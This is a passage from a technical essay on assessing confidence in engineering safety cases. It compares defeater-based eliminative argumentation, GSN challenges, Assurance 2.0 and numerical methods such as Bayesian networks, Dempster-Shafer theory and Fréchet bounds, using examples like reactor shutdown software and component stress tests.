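    - **CC13, residual deficits acceptable:**
      - **CC4:** The oracle detects only 90 per cent of failures
        - **CC5:** the missed responses had nothing obvious in common
        - **CC6:** confidence in the original tests falls only from 99 to 98.4 per cent
      - **CC4:** The testers may have used the wrong version for product A
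        - **CC5:** the records leave a 1 per cent chance
        - **CC6:** the installed version passed 500 tests with product B, and the hard-wired trip provides a second line of defence
  - **CC20:** The results are appropriate evidence for the goal
    - **CC21, credible support:** a recognised method; randomly drawn demands; a simulator checked against plant records
    - **CC22, deficits identified:** a comparison with 240 past shutdowns
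    - **CC23, residual deficits acceptable:**
      - **CC4:** The share of demands from product B is uncertain
        - **CC5:** a share above 10 per cent is unlikely, given 12 cases in 240
        - **CC6:** the claim still meets the 95 per cent requirement at a share of 10 per cent

The lack of tests with product B no longer appears as a deficit, because the new tests resolved it. The restriction has to stay in place until the software passes the new tests.

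The author and the regulator should agree beforehand what to do if one of the new tests fails. The engineers would have to repair the software, and the earlier passes would have come from a different program. Littlewood and Wright calculated how many more passes to require after a failure, for the same target and confidence but with a single set of demands. A failure on demand 1,000 means the repaired software needs another 5,635 passes, whereas a failure on demand 4,602 requires only 2,033 more. Repeating the original test is therefore too lenient after an early failure.

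They give no credit for the repair in their calculation, but they assume that it does not make the software worse, and they admit that this assumption is not cautious enough. A safer rule for the plant would require the larger of their figure and a complete new campaign of 4,603 demands covering both products.

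## Arguing about doubt through objections

The 2011 pattern starts with support for a piece of evidence and then turns to the doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a US government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed starting with the doubts. They argue in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* that a conclusion is justified only to the extent that people have removed the reasons for doubting it.

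The method is called *eliminative induction*. Francis Bacon proposed it in 1620 as a way to establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. On this view, a test that removes no doubt is irrelevant, however well it goes. For example, passing the same stress test a second time adds nothing if the remaining doubt is whether the component can withstand vibration.

### Three kinds of defeater

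A *defeater* is a reason for doubt. Goodenough and colleagues write an argument from evidence E to a claim C in this form:

If E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, ...

R, S and T are defeaters, and the list ends in dots because nobody ever knows all of them. The example given is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

A *rebutting* defeater would make the claim false, such as Harry having renounced his citizenship. An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence, such as the discovery that Harry was born in London. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. If Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, being born there did not make him British. The claim may still be true, since he could have become a citizen another way, but his birthplace is no longer a good reason to believe it.

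In a safety case, undermining defeaters roughly correspond to doubts about trustworthiness, and undercutting defeaters to doubts about appropriateness. For example, a falsified log undermines a stress test. Using a steady load undercuts the test if the component vibrates in service.

The match is imperfect, partly because rebutting defeaters fit neither branch. If a component of the same design has broken in service, the claim is false, but the laboratory may still have run a relevant test and reported it honestly. An author following the 2011 pattern would look for such a breakage only as counter-evidence related to a deficit already listed.

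Authors also draw the line between the other two kinds in different places. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* (2013) gives the example of a claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. One piece of evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities. They class the possibility that the review process was deficient as an undercutting doubt, whereas Hawkins and Kelly would treat a poor procedure or incompetent reviewers as a problem of trustworthiness. Either choice is defensible, since "the reviewers found no ambiguities" can be true even if the reviewers were bad. The *Assurance 2.0* manifesto (2020) counts both too little testing and an oracle evaluated against a previous version of the system as undercutting.

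### Five doubts about one test report

Suppose the claim is that components of a certain design tolerate the defined operating forces, and the evidence is a report that component 1147 carried its rated force for an hour. An engineer lists five defeaters.

| Defeater | Kind | Branch in the 2011 pattern | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component of this design has broken in service | Rebutting | None | Engineers inspected all 40 components in service and found none broken |
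| The laboratory tested a different part | Undermining | Trustworthiness | The serial number on the tested part matches the log |
| The rig applied less force than it recorded | Undermining | Trustworthiness | An outside body checked the rig the day after the test |
| Component 1147 was stronger than most | Undercutting | Appropriateness | The laboratory tested metal from 20 other components and found it just as strong |
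| Vibration in service causes fatigue, which a steady load does not | Undercutting | Appropriateness | Nothing yet |

Goodenough and colleagues would express confidence in the claim as 4|5, read as "four out of five". They take this measure, the *Baconian probability*, from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. 0|5 would mean that nobody had removed any of the doubts, not that the claim was false. 5|5 would mean total confidence until someone raised a sixth doubt.

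In 2013 they introduced the *confidence map*, a diagram that shows the defeaters alongside the claims and evidence. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), it was the forerunner of the notation now called Eliminative Argumentation. When an author breaks a general doubt down into specific ones, only the specific ones are counted. The keypad map contains eight defeaters, but two are general doubts, which leaves six. The evidence removes four, so the count is 4|6. The two open doubts are that the people who tried the keypad were not typical and that the conditions in which they used it were not typical.

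When several claims support a goal, Goodenough and colleagues combine their defeaters and count duplicates once. This avoids inflating the total, but it can hide a serious weakness. If a stress test and a fatigue analysis both depend on the same load survey, an error in the survey counts as one defeater even though it would undermine both.

### Changing the count without changing the component

Suppose the engineer splits the vibration doubt into three, for transport, start-up and normal running. The count goes from 4|5 to 4|7, although nobody has learned anything new about the component. If the engineer instead splits the doubt about the rig into doubts about its force sensor, its recorder and its clock, all of which the outside body checked, the count becomes 6|7. An author can therefore raise the score by splitting only the doubts that are easy to resolve.

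Doubts also differ in how likely they are to be justified. Suppose the vibration doubt has a 30 per cent chance of being justified and each of the other four has a 1 per cent chance. Removing the four less likely doubts gives a count of 4|5 but leaves a 30 per cent chance that a justified doubt remains, whereas removing only the vibration doubt gives 1|5 and leaves a chance of at most 4 per cent.

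Goodenough and colleagues anticipated both problems. They describe a program with four blocks of code and look for errors so severe that any run of the affected block would reveal them. One test runs three blocks successfully, so it removes three of the four rebutting defeaters. But the program has only two paths, and the test follows one, so an author who argued over paths would get 1|2 from the same test. They conclude that nobody should compare counts from different arguments, and point out that one source of doubt remains either way. They also agree that the number should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, but left that to a future report. *Certus* (2025), a language for writing confidence calculations, lets an author treat the credibility of a defeater as a matter of degree.

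In 2013, Goodenough and colleagues wrote that the denominator "is not so interesting" and that readers should look mainly at the doubts that remain. This deals with padding, since adding easy doubts no longer improves the result, but only partly with splitting, since dividing the vibration doubt still turns one open doubt into three. Readers would do better to use the list of doubts and ignore the number. BlackBerry QNX, which used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system, describes the approach as "still not quantitative".

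Another limitation is that the count stops rising while more evidence would still be useful. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that requires 15,000 successful tests. Running 30,000 would not raise the count, because the first 15,000 have already removed the doubt. The count would also stay the same if the plant's shutdown software passed another 4,603 simulated demands. But software that just missed the target would have only a 0.01 per cent chance of passing both campaigns, compared with 1 per cent for one campaign.

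They accept this because they think the count better explains what people have learned. If each block of the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a severe error, the program is 99.6 per cent likely to have no severe errors before testing and 99.9 per cent likely after the test. The probability barely changes, while the count goes from 0|4 to 3|4. Someone deciding whether to use the program would still want to know the probability. For top-level claims, Goodenough and colleagues include the required probability in the claim itself and then look for reasons to doubt the claim.

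### Challenges in GSN

In the 2021 version of GSN, SCSC added a *dialectic extension* for drawing objections in the diagram. A challenge is a dashed arrow with an open head, from a goal or solution to whatever it disputes. A solution used this way is counter-evidence, while a goal is a counter-claim that needs its own argument and evidence. If the challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross over the target to mark it as defeated. Someone can also challenge the challenge, and if they succeed, the original target is no longer defeated.

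SCSC warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge evidence that is valid in its own right when the problem is how the argument uses it. In the vibration example, the stress-test report is accurate, so the challenge belongs on the arrow between the report and the goal. If the author crosses out the report's circle instead, and the report also supports a goal about steady loads in storage, a reader could wrongly conclude that this goal has lost its evidence too. A doubt about a falsified log belongs on the log's circle. SCSC uses the same two positions for assurance claim points.

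If several goals support another goal, the author can't challenge just one of the arrows, because SCSC treats them as a single relationship. The author has to insert a strategy above the supporting goals and challenge the strategy.

SCSC leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads. In one example, a higher goal is supported by three others, which might concern the product, the development process and experience in the field. Counter-evidence defeats one of the three, but the higher goal survives with weaker support. SCSC suggests explaining such decisions in the accompanying text. This flexibility suits real arguments, but two experts could draw different diagrams from the same objection.

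The cross can also be ambiguous. In SCSC's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as the author draws it, but SCSC also allows a process in which the doubt stays open until someone resolves it, so readers need to know which rule the author followed. The vocabulary also varies. In SCSC's guidance on the extension, a challenge "rebuts" if it uses an argument and "undercuts" if it presents evidence, whereas the SEI terms depend on what the challenge attacks. SCSC acknowledges that it uses the words differently elsewhere in the same standard and promises to resolve this in the next version.

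### Defeaters of defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, classify each claim as true, false or unsupported, and use fixed rules for how a defeat spreads. A reviewer can attach a defeater as vague as "I think there's something missing here". They call it a *doubt* until someone investigates it. The claim it affects and every claim above it immediately become unsupported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI systems.

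If an investigation confirms an ordinary defeater, the claim stays unsupported but may still be true, because an objection can show that an argument is inadequate without showing that its conclusion is wrong.

Suppose an engineer objects that vibration will break the component. If the engineer is right, the author has to change the component or the argument, for example by adding a damper and evidence that it works. The author can then mark the defeater as *addressed* and keep it as a comment for future reviewers. If the engineer seems wrong, the author can attach a second-level defeater, such as "vibration will not break the component", and support it with measurements showing that the vibration is too weak to cause fatigue.

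The author can also accept the objection as a residual risk and explain in writing why the risk is tolerable. In the logical assessment, an accepted objection then counts as false, just like a refuted one. A reader who knows only that the case is complete therefore can't tell how many objections the author refuted and how many were accepted.

Under these rules, defeaters are easier to raise than to remove. Finding a gap in the argument for a defeater only makes the defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater blocks the claim just as a true one does. The burden of proof therefore stays with the author of the safety case, which seems right when a mistake could kill someone.

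Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of a newly installed electric light to show how an objection can improve a case. The case's author argues that the light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are all OK. A reviewer objects that these three claims are not enough, because any of the parts could work now but fail soon. After investigating the objection, the author adds a claim about how long the light will keep working.

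They generally favour positive arguments, but they also accommodate the SEI approach. An author can attach the exact negation of a claim, such as "the light is faulty", and refute every reason it could be true. This works only if the list of reasons is complete. Their rules also seem too strict for their own example. Under these rules, a claim that rests on several alternative reasons is true if any one is true, and otherwise it is unsupported, never false. Refuting every reason would therefore leave both "the light is faulty" and the original claim unsupported. The method needs another rule that makes the negated claim false when the author has shown that the list is complete and refuted everything on it. At the time, their software did not yet support reasoning by refutation.

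### A record for each doubt

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) focus on documenting objections. They noticed that several defeaters in the literature were too general to be useful and basically amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good documentation, and designed a form based on them. Each card has an identifier, a type, a version, a date and a status, followed by six questions. The table gives illustrative answers to these questions for the vibration doubt.

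| Question | What the author records | Entry for the vibration doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The objection, its source, and the claim or evidence it affects | A maintenance engineer doubts that the stress test shows strength in service |
| Why? | The rationale, assumptions and severity | The rig applied a steady load, and fatigue could break the component |
| Who? | The reviewers' expertise and any automated tools | A specialist in metal fatigue; no tools |
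| When? | The trigger, frequency and stage of the system's life | Whenever the machine runs, with more risk as it ages |
| Where? | The part of the system and the operating conditions | The component's mounting, at high speed |
| How? | Mitigation, monitoring, their limitations and the remaining risk | Yearly inspections, which could miss cracks inside the metal |

The severity entry partly addresses the complaint about counting, since it shows readers that vibration matters more than the rig's clock. The version and date help anyone who changes the machine years later check whether the old answer still applies.

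Gohar and colleagues tried the form on two systems, a small drone and a molecular program that computes with strands of DNA. They also published 12 more cards covering seven systems. They report that reviewers could understand the cards, but they give no measurements and leave user studies to future work. So there is no good evidence yet that the cards help reviewers find more problems or make better decisions.

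The drone example shows why the extra detail can be worthwhile. The safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors would make the detection of nearby aircraft more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. But filling in a form doesn't guarantee accuracy. The card gives the affected claim as C3.2, while the accompanying text calls it G1.2, even though one purpose of the form is to trace objections to the right claim.

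Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out or misclassify serious doubts to make a case look stronger. The cards don't prevent this, because an author can write excellent cards for trivial doubts and none for the important ones.

### Using defeaters in the 2011 pattern

Goodenough and colleagues translate the 2011 pattern into their own terms. Assurance deficits become defeaters, and credible support becomes the arguments that remove defeaters. Residual deficits become the defeaters that remain, and the author argues that confidence is sufficient despite them.

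This makes the standard for support stricter. An expired calibration certificate can count as credible support in the 2011 pattern. In an eliminative argument, it has to remove doubt about whether the rig was accurate on the day of the test, which it doesn't do by itself. Authors also have to look for reasons the claim might be false, so they are more likely to find a component that has already broken.

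The three kinds of defeater help with the search for doubts, for which Hawkins and colleagues gave no procedure. An author can go through each claim, item of evidence and step in the reasoning and ask what would defeat it. This shows the author where to look but doesn't provide a method for finding the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search to hazard analysis but leave methods for it to a separate document.

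The SEI approach gives authors less help in deciding which doubts they can accept. If a test reveals that a system sometimes fails at low temperatures, Goodenough and colleagues allow authors to fix the system or narrow the claim, for example by excluding use below freezing. They leave readers to decide which open doubts are important enough to deserve more work. The count has no equivalent of sensitivity, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the safety argument could survive if the vibration doubt proved justified. Authors still need the 2011 pattern's claims about residual deficits or the risk limits in Assurance 2.0.

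Goodenough's definition of confidence as "absence of doubt", in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, can also favor authors who fail to think of objections. An author who thinks of two objections and answers both has a count of 2|2, or total confidence. A colleague who thinks of 20 and answers 18 has only 18|20, but probably understands the component much better. The 2011 pattern partly guards against this problem because the first author would also have to show positive reasons for relying on the test and defend the claim that the search for doubts was adequate. Authors can keep that safeguard by writing the deficits under CC12 and CC22 as specific defeaters and leaving the rest of the pattern unchanged.

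## Putting numbers on confidence

Hawkins and colleagues presented their confidence argument in words and did not calculate confidence. Several research groups have since proposed ways to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves, and some began this work before 2011.

Most methods for quantifying confidence treat it as a *subjective probability*, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. An engineer who is 0.95 confident that a test is appropriate should be willing to risk £19 to win £1 on it. Two engineers can give different numbers without either being mistaken. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective estimate of the probability that it is true.

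Confidence in a claim is different from a probability stated within the claim. In "The shutdown software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands", the probability describes the software. The regulator's 95 per cent confidence in that claim reflects what people know, so more tests can raise it without changing the software.

In the examples below, an assessor is 0.99 confident that a stress-test report is trustworthy and 0.95 confident that the test is appropriate for the claim.

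### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows running from each statement to those that depend on it. The assessor gives each statement a probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it, and software calculates the other probabilities.

For the stress test, arrows could run from "the report is trustworthy" and "the test is appropriate" to "the component tolerates the defined forces". Suppose the assessor thinks the last claim is 98 per cent likely if the first two are true, and 50 per cent likely otherwise. If the first two are independent, both are true with probability 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, so

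P(claim) = 0.9405 × 0.98 + 0.0595 × 0.5 = 0.951

The second term accounts for the possibility that the component is strong even if the test was worthless. Confidence in the evidence (0.94) and confidence in the claim (0.95) are therefore different quantities, although they are close here.

A network can also represent shared causes. Suppose the laboratory is 90 per cent likely to be competent. A competent laboratory always writes a trustworthy report and chooses an appropriate test, while an incompetent one writes a trustworthy report 90 per cent of the time and chooses an appropriate test 50 per cent of the time. The probabilities of a trustworthy report and an appropriate test are still 0.99 and 0.95, but the chance of having both rises slightly, to 0.945.

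Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks for claims that depend on each other in complicated ways. A safety case diagram doesn't show these dependencies, so a person has to work them out. In their example, they report that the tests pass an incorrect program 33 per cent of the time, or 13 per cent if engineers first insist on a specification that is easy to test against, but the probabilities they print give 14 and 8 per cent. The published results fit an 86 per cent chance that a faulty oracle passes an incorrect program, whereas the printed table has 30 per cent. A testable specification helps in either case, so their advice still holds, but few readers would notice the discrepancy without rebuilding the network.

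### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An assessor might give a claim a probability of 0.5 either because there is strong evidence on both sides or because there is no evidence. *Dempster-Shafer theory* distinguishes these cases by letting the assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. For a simple claim, the assessor divides a total of 1 among belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Belief plus uncertainty is the claim's *plausibility*, the highest probability that the evidence allows.

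The table shows one way of dividing up the assessor's opinions about the stress test, with plausibilities that match the earlier probabilities.

| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report is trustworthy | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| The test is appropriate | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

If the two opinions rest on separate information, the belief in both claims together is the product of the individual beliefs, and the plausibility is the product of the individual plausibilities. The 0.94 from the earlier calculation is now the most favourable figure, and the reader can see that 22 per cent of the question remains unsettled.

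Dempster's rule of combination is for a different situation, in which two independent sources give evidence about the same claim. It discards the combinations in which the sources contradict each other and scales up the rest. Applying it to trustworthiness and appropriateness would give a belief of 0.98, higher than either belief alone, which is wrong because a well-chosen test can't make up for a falsified log.

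### Twelve proposals and their counterexamples

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals from fifteen papers. Five of the proposals used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Patrick Graydon had also co-written the 2011 paper on confidence arguments.

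For each proposal, they tried to reproduce the published example and then changed it to see whether the method would give an implausible answer. They kept the original weights and formulas where possible, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example too unclear to vary.

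Their first counterexample concerns a method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, which uses Dempster-Shafer theory. Graydon and Holloway expanded its example to a system with 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a formal proof gives a belief of 0.8 that engineers have eliminated the hazard. For the last, a fault tree gives belief, disbelief and uncertainty of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and tests give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule combines the two beliefs as follows:

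(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.66 / 0.81 = 0.815

The method then takes the average over all the hazards, which is 0.801. Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the proof tool for hazard 20, so the proof is worthless. Belief that this hazard is gone falls to 0.05 and disbelief rises to 0.9, but the average barely changes:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

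Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument because its uncertainty was high relative to its belief. Here uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes even though one hazard has almost no support. In another version, operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the safety case allows, but the belief is still 0.777.

Graydon and Holloway also merged the first 19 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that belief then fell from 0.765 to 0.079 and uncertainty rose to 0.868, which made the argument unacceptable. But they divided the total by 21 when only three hazards were left. Dividing by three gives a belief of 0.555 and an uncertainty of 0.075. The method is still too sensitive to how people count hazards, but the argument would have passed both before and after the merge.

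The second counterexample is a Bayesian network by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues for the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. One input is confidence that the hazard list is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9 per cent | 89.996 per cent |
| 85 per cent (original) | 89.460 per cent |
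| 0.1 per cent | 86.404 per cent |

An assessor who was almost certain that the list of hazards was incomplete would still be 86 per cent confident in the system. The results imply that an incomplete list reduces confidence in the argument's premises by only 4 per cent, which is far too little when the missing hazard could kill someone. Zhao and colleagues had called the relevant table of probabilities "very arbitrary".

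### What the NASA study establishes

Graydon and Holloway conclude that the methods need more validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for accepting a critical system. They place the burden of proof on those who propose a method, and they found that only two of the proposals included any empirical evaluation.

One study was an experiment in which a method's answers differed from those of 31 students by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on a verbal scale. The students' own answers varied by about as much when they repeated an assessment. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to tune the method. The other study was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about a method agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Neither study shows whether systems with high calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

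Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that the NASA study doesn't show that probability theory is wrong. It also doesn't show that calculation is worse than unaided judgement, because they didn't compare the two. A method that fails in extreme cases can still be more accurate than experts on average, although they point out that only experiments or historical studies could demonstrate this. They suggest first checking whether different people get similar results when they apply a method to the same argument.

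Their counterexamples count most against approving a system because its final number is high enough. In both cases, anyone who read the inputs would have seen the problem immediately.

### A bound that needs no independence

Multiplying 0.99 by 0.95 is correct only if the two claims are independent. A *Fréchet bound*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, avoids this assumption:

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

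To see why, imagine 100 equally likely situations. The report is untrustworthy in one of them, and the test is inappropriate in five. In the worst case, these are six different situations, which leaves 94 in which both claims are true. In the best case, the report is untrustworthy in one of the same five situations, which leaves 95. So the assessor's confidence that both claims are true is between 0.94 and 0.95, however the claims are related.

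With more claims, the lower bound on confidence that all of them are true is 1 minus the sum of the doubts. Twenty claims at 0.99 each give at least 0.80. The figure is about 0.82 if the claims are independent, and can be as high as 0.99 if all the doubts have the same cause. A shared cause helps here because every claim has to be true, so confidence is higher when the failures coincide. A shared cause does harm when one item of evidence is meant to back up another, as the calculations by Littlewood and Wright showed.

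With a hundred claims at 0.99, the bound falls to zero and is uninformative. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this calculation, along with simple multiplication, but now consider both too conservative for general use because confidence keeps falling towards the top of the argument. Some of that fall is real, though, since a hundred independent claims at 0.99 have only a 37 per cent chance of all being true.

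### A rule for each kind of step

In their 2025 method, Bloomfield and Rushby choose the calculation according to how the supporting claims are related. They imagine all the ways the main claim could be false and ask which of these ways each supporting claim rules out. The table applies their rules to confidences of 0.99 and 0.95.

| Relation between the supporting claims | Calculation | Result |
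|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.94 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using P(B given A) for the second | 0.9405 if B doesn't depend on A |
| Each covers a separate part of the concerns | Average, weighted by importance | 0.97 with equal weights |
| Each independently addresses all the concerns | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.9995 |
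| One covers everything that the other does | Take the larger | At least 0.99 |

Only the first two rules suit trustworthiness and appropriateness, because the evidence needs both. The other three give more than 0.95, which is impossible for two claims that both have to be true. The choice of rule can matter more than the inputs. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby combine confidence in three claims and get results from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the rule. A safety case author who uses the method should defend the choice of rule as carefully as the numbers.

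Bloomfield and Rushby normally assume complete confidence in the step from the evidence to the measured claim, because that claim should only state what the evidence is. They let assessors use a lower figure, and assessors need to do so if they doubt the evidence is trustworthy, for example because they suspect a falsified log or a mix-up of parts.

They also multiply the result by confidence in any side condition, which can be too harsh. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, together they give 99.5 per cent. But the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that they are diverse and independent enough, so the final figure is 89.5 per cent, lower than for testing alone. If the side condition fails only because the two methods share a weakness, testing still gives 95 per cent.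 Allowing for this gives

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.99

### Do the counterexamples still apply?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is not susceptible to the counterexamples, most of which arise because other methods calculate confidence in unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after they have dealt with objections and found the argument logically sound.

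The reply works well for the incomplete hazard list. In their version, completeness is a side condition, so confidence in safety is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, with the original input. It falls to 0.09 per cent with the pessimistic input of 0.1 per cent, which they misquote as 0.01 per cent. The formula gives a sensible answer even if nobody checks the logic first.

For the 21 hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby would also take an average, because they treat the supporting claims in an argument over hazards as covering separate parts of the concerns. They acknowledge that the average is not very sensitive to one weak claim, so they depend on the logical check. They argue that no assessor would accept the claim about hazard 20 as true, so the assessment would stop there.

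That is reasonable when confidence is 0.05, but a less extreme case is harder. Suppose the assessor is 0.99 confident about each of 20 hazards and 0.70 confident about the last, and decides that this is just enough to call the claim true. With equal weights, the method gives

(20 × 0.99 + 0.70) / 21 = 0.976

But the claim that engineers have dealt with all 21 hazards cannot be more probable than the claim that they have dealt with the last one, so confidence in it can't exceed 0.70. The Fréchet bound puts it at 0.50 or higher. The average of 0.976 is how likely the system is to cope with one hazard picked at random, which may be useful for estimating risk but isn't confidence in the claim as written. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that the numbers will draw attention to weakly supported claims, and the numbers can do that provided people look at the individual figures as well as the top one.

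The method does better on how hazards are counted. Suppose two claims have confidences of 95 and 50 per cent, which average 72.5 per cent. If someone splits the first into ten claims at 95 per cent each, the plain average rises to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived and expect confidence in the smaller claims to change. Their own weights are a better answer. If the first claim accounts for half the risk, each of its ten parts should get a twentieth of the weight, and the result stays at 72.5 per cent.

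The hazard list counterexample therefore doesn't apply to the new method, and the counting counterexample doesn't apply if the weights reflect the risk. The masking counterexample still applies to the calculation, although the logical check detects its most obvious forms.

### Three values instead of a scale

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (2025) does not express confidence in numbers. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, who work mainly at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, object that readers can't tell from a number how someone arrived at it. Two assessors might both write 0.95, one after studying hundreds of similar tests and the other after guessing, and the calculation would give the same result.

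In one approach, an assessor classifies each claim as true, false or uncertain. To call a claim true or false, the assessor needs strong knowledge, which has four requirements: the evidence points consistently in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, the source is trusted or independently checked, and the method is recognised and properly applied. If the knowledge is weaker, the claim is uncertain unless the assessor can treat it as an assumption that somebody will control.

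When a step needs a justification, its conclusion takes the value of the supporting argument if the justification is true and is uncertain otherwise. An inappropriate test therefore leaves the claim uncertain rather than false, as a confirmed defeater does in Assurance 2.0.

The method also prevents masking. If engineers have failed to deal with one of 21 hazards, the claim that they have dealt with all of them is false, however good the other evidence is. The disadvantage is that one small uncertainty has the same effect as fifty large ones. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties, but the method gives people writing an argument no way to decide which doubt to address first. They illustrate the method on a tool that detects cracks, and say they have not yet tested it on real cases.

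### Confidence in every link

The opposite approach is to give numbers to every part of the argument. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) want a single set of rules for calculating confidence in a whole GSN diagram. The rules would be compositional, meaning that the result for each claim depends only on the elements beneath it and the links that connect them. They use subjective logic, a method of calculating with belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

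Each arrow has its own two opinions about how likely the conclusion is, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. These opinions express how far the evidence supports the claim, so a confidence argument for an asserted solution could supply them. Herd and colleagues suggest assurance claim points as one place to attach their justification.

In the example, the arrow from an item of evidence to a goal has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Evidence with a belief of 0.90 then gives the goal a belief of about 0.86. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top goal is only 0.86, because each link adds some uncertainty. An assessor can see from this that better test reports wouldn't help much and that the reasoning needs improvement.

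Their example also assumes that if a premise is false, its conclusion is certainly false. This is wrong for most evidence, though they describe it as conservative. If the laboratory falsified its log, the component may still be strong, so the assessor should generally record uncertainty about its strength rather than disbelief, which would suggest that someone had found a weak component.

Herd and colleagues list two main remaining problems. Some of their rules assume that items of evidence come from separate information, which is often untrue, for example when several measurements use the same data. People also have to supply more opinions as the argument gets larger.

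### Where the inputs come from

Many of the problems so far are calculation errors, which reviewers can correct once they find them. An average can hide a failed proof, a network can give too little weight to a missing hazard, and someone can divide by the wrong number. Reviewers can find such errors by setting an input to an extreme value, or by checking that confidence that several claims are all true doesn't exceed confidence in the weakest one.

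Correct arithmetic doesn't make the result reliable if the 0.99 was a guess. Graydon and Holloway note that some industries have surveys of how often components fail, but that similar data about safety techniques is not generally available. None of the papers they reviewed gave substantial evidence that expert estimates were good enough to replace such data.

One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples shows how a questionnaire can produce a misleading input. Sunil Nair and colleagues had built a method on the 2011 pattern, with separate scores for trustworthiness and appropriateness. The questions about a hazard log's trustworthiness include whether someone independent checked the log, whether there are attendance records, and whether there is information about the staff's competence. In the counterexample, two engineers with a long history of incompetence work independently and have a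 record of attending training. The answer to each question is yes, including the last, because a record of incompetence is information about competence. The log therefore scores very highly.

A laboratory could get better figures for trustworthiness by having outsiders audit its old reports. If they checked 299 randomly chosen reports and found no serious flaw, this would support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 have one. The audit would have to be able to find such flaws, and the laboratory's practices must not have changed since those reports were written. Appropriateness is harder to measure, because someone would have to follow components into service to learn how often those that passed the test later failed.

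Small errors in the inputs can also change the result a lot. Twenty claims with 0.99 confidence in each give a Fréchet bound of 0.80, but at 0.98 the bound is 0.60. Few experts could reliably tell a 1 per cent doubt from a 2 per cent doubt about a single report, yet that difference could decide whether a system meets a threshold.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the probabilities in their network as "plucked from the air". They argue that the relationships between the numbers matter more than the exact values, and that trying different inputs can help authors choose what evidence to collect. This use of the numbers is easier to defend than basing approval on a threshold. If raising confidence in the test oracle from 0.90 to 0.99 greatly affects the result, but a similar increase for the calibration record doesn't, the author knows to work on the oracle first. That conclusion is reasonably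 safe if it holds across all the values the experts consider possible.

Many practitioners remain unconvinced by numerical estimates of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, in which participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". An author who calculates confidence can partly answer this objection by reporting a range and giving the reasons for each input beside it. A reviewer who disagrees with an estimate can then replace it and recalculate.

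## Whether confidence should be argued separately

Hawkins and colleagues expected that moving the reasons for confidence out of the safety argument would shorten it, expose its weak points and make it easier to review. They report preliminary experience only on clarity and length, not on whether reviewers found more weaknesses or finished sooner.

The prediction that the safety argument will be shorter is true almost by definition, because its author moves claims out of it. But the safety case as a whole can get much longer. For the reactor's shutdown software, the safety argument contains one goal and one solution, while the confidence argument contains 18 claims.

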